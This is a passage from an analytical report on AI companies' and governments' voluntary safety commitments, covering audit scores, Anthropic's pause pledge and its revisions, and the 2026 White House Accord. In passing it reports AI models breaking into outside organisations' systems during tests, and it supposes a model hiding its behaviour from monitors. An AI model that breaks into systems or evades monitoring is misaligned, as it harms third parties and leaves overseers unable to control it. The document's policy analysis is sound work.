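| A bad rating is costly | Mild embarrassment | Embarrassment, higher premiums, sometimes dismissal |
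| A regulator can step in | Yes, but with no established link to the program | Yes, and INPO can alert it |

INPO met all four conditions, so its success cannot show which mattered most. The evidence that shared liability helps comes almost entirely from nuclear power, and even there it was not enough to produce effective self-regulation. In 1975, Congress made reactor operators share the cost of major accidents, but the operators did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Trout notes that the 1975 scheme collected money only after an accident, whereas the later mutual insurer charged premiums in advance.

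Inspection has been tried in more places, and its results depend on what the inspectors look at. Among these industry schemes, the evidence on costly ratings comes mainly from INPO, although the FATF's grey list provides similar evidence for governments. Chemical companies were subject to a growing body of environmental law throughout the period, so the existence of a regulator cannot by itself explain the difference between their program and INPO. INPO's advantage was that the NRC could act on what INPO's inspectors found. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, generalizes that effective programs need outside coercion and impartial evaluation, which gives these two conditions somewhat broader support.

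King and Lenox, who describe their study as a single case, also note two differences that Rees had identified between the nuclear and chemical industries. Far fewer companies run reactors than make chemicals, and government regulation limited competition between the reactor operators. AI resembles nuclear power in that few companies can build frontier models. These companies also share a reputation, and Trout argues that one developer's carelessness could set back the whole industry. But an AI company that delays a model has strong reason to fear losing customers to a rival, whereas a utility had little reason to fear this when it shut down a reactor for repairs.

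## Audits of whether AI companies kept their commitments

AI companies made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Some of the wording was vague, such as "protecting children."

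The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. The White House created no way to check whether they did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises, recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each company without a safety framework promised to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The frameworks were to explain when a severe risk becomes intolerable and how the company would stay below that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit evaluator METR, quotes the most demanding clause, which commits a company "not to develop or deploy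 a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive audit of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

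Weight security has three indicators: a program to detect employees who might steal a model, secure storage, and limits on which staff have access. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program" to protect their weights. Anthropic got 1 on that indicator because its safety framework mentions an insider risk program. Amazon got 0 because the scorers found no evidence of a program specific to Nova, its flagship model. Both companies had published evidence of secure storage, but neither had published evidence of limited access. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67 percent, and Amazon scored one out of three, or 33 percent.

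Across all 30 indicators, OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Weight security had the lowest average of any commitment, 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. (The study's results section gives 23 percent instead. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among the companies with zero but Wang and colleagues' full table shows at 100 percent.)

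Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The September signers had only two fewer months to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Signing early doesn't seem to have mattered in itself, because Inflection signed in July and scored only 37 percent.

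The other six July signers had the six highest scores in the study. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Membership helped them earn points on two indicators about sharing information, but that accounts for only a small part of their 34-percentage-point lead over the other ten companies.

### What a disclosure score leaves out

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore keep the other seven and still score zero on them. This is a particular problem for weight security, because publishing the details of a defense may help thieves get around it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

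Some scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. The scorers also gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions undermined them. Meta got its child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

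The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies selling a product have reason to do that anyway. Part of the search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so companies could earn points for things they did before making the commitments. For comparison, the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no companies that refused to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment six months after making it, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed anything.

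Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an earlier review published a year after the first signatures, looked more closely at the quality of what companies had done. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded flaws in its models. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment's wording was so vague that even this bounty arguably complied.

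Wang and colleagues, using evidence through the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties. OpenAI may have improved its program between the two reviews, or the reviews may have applied different standards, since the wording is vague.

### Who published a safety framework

The main promise from Seoul is easier to check, because the only question is whether a company has published a framework. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the 12 signatories that had published one by then. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.

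Many of the companies that did publish were late or left something out. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months late.

Even so, the frameworks are the best evidence in any of these audits that a commitment changed what companies did. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having published one before the pledge's deadline, and says 13 other companies intended to. By the time of Stelling and colleagues' comparison, nine more companies had published frameworks, and all twelve are signatories. The pledge gave companies a common task and a date, and at least some of the nine would probably not have written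 a framework so soon without it, though some might have published one anyway, particularly as European and Californian rules on frameworks approached.

The pledge had less effect on the others. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, were still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full framework.

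### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. (G42 came third with 24 percent, and SaferAI had helped to write its framework.)

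The low scores partly reflect how demanding these standards are for a young industry. But a company that copied the best provision any competitor had adopted on each criterion would score 51 percent, so most companies could do much better without devising new provisions.

The frameworks are weakest on what the Seoul text specifically asked for. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all fall together. Because of wording like this, outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

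A score for the text of a company's framework also doesn't show whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a standard report on a model's tests and limits, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

### Where the scores stood in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table's earlier figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

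| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Score, December 2025 | Score and grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) |
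| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Seven of the eight companies graded both times scored lower in July. The top three companies' scores changed too little to mean much, since the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. xAI's score fell more, and for the first time the company did not return the institute's survey.

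The longer trend is better for two of the leading companies. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, gives the grades from the first index. Anthropic got a C, and the other five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got D+ or lower.

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments poorly predicts its grade here. The four companies with the highest grades all signed, but Mistral also signed and scored below both companies that did not. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of signing from differences in size, country and attitude to risk.

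A bad grade also does not show that a company broke a promise, because the index covers matters on which the companies had made no such commitments, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute also relies mainly on public information and assumes that official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the index cannot show whether they have improved in this area, which had the lowest score of the White House commitments.

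A framework's score depends heavily on the standard used to grade it. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34 percent, while the institute's experts gave a later version a B−, even though they drew on indicators and evidence that SaferAI had developed. The rankings are somewhat more informative, but they also differ. Meta's framework ranked slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's in the SaferAI study but behind it in the index.

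### Which promises companies kept, and what they cost

None of these audits measured what it cost a company to keep a promise, so the costs in the last column are rough judgments. The scores are Wang and colleagues' averages for the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, as of the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Average score | Likely cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% (84% among companies that make them) | Low, as a shared industry standard exists |
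| Report publicly on models | 64% | Low for capabilities, higher for unflattering test results |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Low, as many kinds of research count |
| Share safety information | 53% | Low for joining a forum, higher for revealing dangers |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | 35% | Expert staff, and time before release |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Varies widely |
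| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Modest payments, possible embarrassment |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Expensive security, and less convenient research |

Companies generally did better on the promises that were easier to keep, as the theory of shallow commitments predicts. The pattern is clearer within single commitments, where only the difficulty changes. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share nonpublic information with the government. All 16 described their models' capabilities, while five published safety evaluations. Seven tested their own models by trying to make them misbehave, and only two covered every type of risk that the commitment listed.

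Cost doesn't explain all the low scores. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap, and half got nothing for bug bounties, which many software companies already run. Some signatories hardly develop models, so parts of the commitments had little to do with their business. Weight security is both expensive and secret, and its low score could reflect the expense or the secrecy.

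These scores barely cover the most demanding promise, which is to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control. Auditors can check whether a framework includes that promise, but it does not constrain a company until the company has such a model. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

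## Case histories of AI company commitments under pressure

By June 2026, four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and Anthropic's pledge was the earliest of these. Anthropic has published each version of its policy with the reasons for the changes, so outsiders can follow what happened to the pledge as the company's models improved. The same four questions matter for each company's pledge: what the company promised, what made the pledge hard to keep, whether the company kept, reinterpreted, rewrote or dropped it, and who reacted.

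### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, the first level above what its models then required, added stronger defenses against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more.

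Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They also trace how an exception to this promise changed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be unconditional. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

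In the policy's first year, Anthropic broke it only in small ways. The company itself reported four shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and another that did not establish the required safety margin. These look like the innocent lapses that the managerial theory expects. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, and with the missing margin by noting in the new policy that it could not yet measure one.

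The policy faced a more serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. To meet that standard, it had built classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic says the policy gave it the incentive to build them. It is plausible that the policy constrained the company in this way, but the claim comes from the company itself. Some other companies now use similar classifiers. They may have followed Anthropic's example, as Anthropic suggests. But if they had their own reasons to build them, Anthropic might also have done so without a promise.

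That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to start meeting it.

| Version | What changed | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests, broader exception for rivals' conduct | Looser |
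| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs, separate thresholds for AI research | More detailed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No duty under ASL-3 to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause, but regular public reports on risk | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
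| 3.2, April 2026 | Power for a trust that oversees the company to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to judge |

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much less clear than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time these studies finished. Anthropic could not use such evidence to persuade rivals or governments to act.

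It also complained that governments had done little and now cared more about competitiveness and growth. It doubted that one company could provide the safeguards it had planned for higher levels, citing a finding by RAND, a research organization, that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible."

Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it paused and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report, as a further reason, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

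Unclear thresholds do not by themselves justify dropping the promise. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in 2025 and added the safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The difference by 2026 was that it expected the next set to cost more. It says that in 2023 it already thought some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. The promise therefore rested partly on the hope that others would join in, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where it expected the most difficulty.

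The theory of shallow commitments predicts this behavior, with one difference. Governments in the supplier regimes usually reinterpreted an awkward rule without changing its text. Anthropic considered a similar approach, defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic could also rewrite the text without anyone's agreement outside the company, whereas the United States needed the other members' consent to loosen the missile regime's rules on drones.

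### What replaced the pause

Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Most of the more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt these if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is similar.

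Suppose a new model needs protection from government hackers and no rival protects its own models that well. Under version 2, Anthropic had to build that protection or invoke an exception that required it to argue publicly for regulation. Under version 3, it can release the model and explain the gap in its next report. The weights might be equally exposed in both cases, but under version 2 Anthropic had to take a visible step to lower its safeguards, and critics could have held it to account for that.

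The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it decided to proceed. The reports also cover models used only internally, if they pose significant extra risks. Outside experts must review a report in certain circumstances, but Anthropic said in February that none of its current models required this. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared." By April it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which was easy to meet because a company can launch a project whenever it likes. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

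The new policy also changed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, leaving only a higher one for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having found the old threshold impossible to measure, and also with its not wanting to be caught crossing it.

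### Critics, investors and a pause without a promise

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. Although they had always thought a pause unlikely, they still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release will not have the same effect. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem of rivals, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

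The harshest public criticism came nine months later in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The signatories include Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. "Quietly" does not fairly describe version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long public explanation. It better describes the footnote changes, although the company logged those too.

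Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on November 18, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The timing made the sale a good test of whether a damaged reputation would cost the company money. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's own newsletter. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have raised without the criticism, but it plainly did not deter investors. The damage may be greater among early supporters. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes the company as losing allies that helped build it.

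Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company paused. (The old promise went further, because it covered training as well as release.)

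OpenAI had similarly halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It too had weakened or dropped its pledge to pause by then. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, which seems a likelier cause than anything in their policies. If companies show restraint without a promise, it is harder to credit a promise for the same behavior elsewhere. Such restraint also counts against the argument that no company can stop while its rivals continue, though a pause announced so recently is little evidence of how long a company can sustain one.

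### Clauses that depend on rivals

Like Anthropic, other AI companies have made their safeguards conditional on what other developers do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month has a similar effect because of how it defines risk. Its highest risk category covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model is less likely to qualify if a rival's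 model already offers the same help.

All three companies wrote these provisions a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, so they cannot be a reaction to it.

Conditional promises can work, and the uniform commitment that worked best in the Munich experiment was conditional. Its condition applied automatically, and every player could see it. Under the AI clauses, by contrast, each company decides for itself whether a rival has moved first and whether that rival's safeguards are comparable, and it does so when it most wants to release a model.

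The clauses could also lead companies to relax their safeguards one after another. Suppose a developer with no safety framework releases a model that gives real help with biological weapons. OpenAI then relaxes one safeguard to match, and Google DeepMind cites both releases when it relaxes its own. Both companies could have fully complied with their policies, yet the least careful developer would have set the standard for all of them, much as the lowest proposal did in Munich. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it offers weak protection because each relaxed safeguard adds little to a danger that already exists.

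### Late documents at Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. In 2023 it had promised the White House it would publish reports on all significant new models, and at the Seoul summit it had promised to be open about how it assessed risks and whether outsiders took part in the assessments. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and fuller results more than a month after the release.

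Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model, so Google was reinterpreting its promise, much as members of the supplier regimes had reinterpreted theirs. That August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British legislators had signed an open letter, organized by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them. The legislators could embarrass the company but could not penalize it, because the promise had no force in British law.

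Keeping the promise in full would mainly have delayed Google's release. Waiting a month for the paperwork would have left the company without a leading model on the market while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks. Publishing the paperwork late let Google keep most of the promise without that delay, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read about its risks.

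xAI published its framework six months late. In February 2025 it published only a draft, which applied to future models. It said it would finish a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline too. Cost is a poorer explanation here, because a framework costs little to write, especially when several competitors have already published theirs. The company probably gave it a low priority. Watchdog groups and journalists complained, with no visible effect on xAI's business.

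### The White House Accord of September 2026

xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was among the signatories when the companies made their next joint promise. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The summer's break-ins had alarmed the public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems without permission, as well as incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

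The signatories agreed on four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

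The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own line to the safety team would have been more likely to hear those warnings. But none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model.

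The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The text allows for future laws, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. The companies therefore have little reason to fear legislation if they fall short.

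The terms were also largely the companies' own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, although both had signed the White House commitments of 2023. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. This suggests that the commitment was shallow, at least for the companies with the most developed safety programs.

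At first the accord had no dates either. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists, but not how much authority it has |
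| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Whether the company has published them |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Little, since the promise is only to aim for a meeting |

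The White House is following up more closely than it did in 2023. A task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, now meets with the companies, and specific dates make delay easier to see. But the announced terms set no date for auditors to finish their work and don't require them to publish their findings. Minimum standards are due in January, though it is unclear who decides what the minimum is. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described them as "minimum internal standards," which could differ from one company to the next.

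A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and setting standards that it already satisfies. What the auditors can see and say will therefore matter more than whether the company met a deadline.

### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside assessors before the White House set its deadline for auditors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff members of the evaluator METR access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

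OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These terms address a weakness in the disclosure scores, which rest mostly on what companies choose to publish. An assessor inside the company can compare a safety report with the internal test results and ask staff what was left out. For Anthropic, the arrangement goes well beyond the outside review that version 3.0 requires. Williams and Freund had criticized that policy because the company set its own goals and judged its own progress. They also reported Anthropic's view that wider outside review was not yet feasible for lack of established organizations to do it. Eight months later,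 Anthropic was willing to admit an outside organization.

The rights to redact and delay could still matter a great deal. Suppose an assessor finds that a model can hide its behavior from the company's monitors, and OpenAI asks for two months to fix the problem before publication. The delay may be responsible, since an early report could help people exploit the flaw. But if the model goes on sale in the meantime, customers and other developers will learn of the danger too late to act on it. Members of the supplier regimes had the same problem when a denial notification arrived after the sale. How willing an assessor is to refuse such a request will depend partly on whether it fears losing access.

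Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the inspectors of American nuclear plants can alert a regulator with that power. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them.

Hiring these assessors may also make the December deadline easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to meet, because the accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. If the White House accepts the existing arrangements, neither company will have to do anything new. The deadline would then mostly affect SpaceX, Meta, Google and Nvidia, whose choice of auditors will be a better test of whether the accord changes what companies do.

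### What companies tell one another

Developers can also warn each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and worrying capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

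Every member has an interest in sharing the flaws it finds. If Google discovers a phrasing that gets past its filters on chemical weapons, the same phrasing may well work on Claude, and an attack using any company's model would hurt them all. This is close to a pure coordination problem, so the exchange can work without penalties.

Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because it may reveal how far ahead a company is. The agreement also has no counterpart to the no-undercut rule, so if Anthropic tells the other members that it has held back a model because it gives too much help with pathogens, OpenAI has no duty to consult Anthropic before releasing a model that gives the same help. The warning might persuade OpenAI to wait, but it would also reveal that a competitor's product is off the market.

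A stronger rule would raise legal problems that governments do not face when they coordinate export licenses. Competitors that agree to keep products off the market risk breaking competition law, even if their motive is safety, so they would probably need a government's permission to go much further.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange works, because members share the information in confidence. American auditors could at least count the denial notifications in each supplier regime, but nobody has published a comparable count for the Forum.

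## AI commitments by governments and their conversion into law

Governments can pass laws to carry out their promises. The supplier regimes take effect this way, with each member writing the common list into its own export law. Since 2023, governments have issued several joint declarations about frontier AI. California, New York and the European Union have also made some safety measures compulsory, but they drew more on AI companies' safety frameworks than on governments' promises to one another.

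### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." The United States and China signed. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again, and they did both. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley, came out in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Neither promise required much of them or restricted what anyone could build.

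Governments went further in Seoul in May 2024, at the summit where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, this time without China, aimed to prepare proposals on when a model's risks become severe, in time for the next summit in France. Shared thresholds would have given companies a standard they had not written themselves.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* notes that the summit's declaration contains nothing concrete about AI risks and does not mention the safety report. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised." Companies' new frameworks were due at the summit, but presentations about them took place in hotels around the city.

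Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris AI summit declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, while US vice president JD Vance warned the summit against over-regulation, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. A count of signatures would not show that their objections differed.

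Both governments, along with China and more than 80 others, endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. Downs and colleagues had suggested that widening an agreement's membership might reduce its depth. The summits fit that pattern, although a new host with different priorities could also explain the change of subject.

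### The institutes and their new names

By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had an institute for testing advanced AI models, or something similar. An international network with ten members formed in November 2024.

In 2025, the British and US institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. In February, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to threats such as cyberattacks, crime and chemical weapons. In June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose duties include resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

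The American AI safety institute outlived the executive order that had directed much of its early work, which suggests that governments have not simply abandoned their promises. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office but kept the institute. Presidents who disagree about regulation can both use an agency that tests whether a model helps hackers, and this usefulness probably protected the institute more than the Bletchley declaration did.

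Technical problems also limit what the institutes can promise. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe. A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and testers cannot anticipate every way the model might cause harm. So a government trying to verify another country's restraint could not rely on test results alone.

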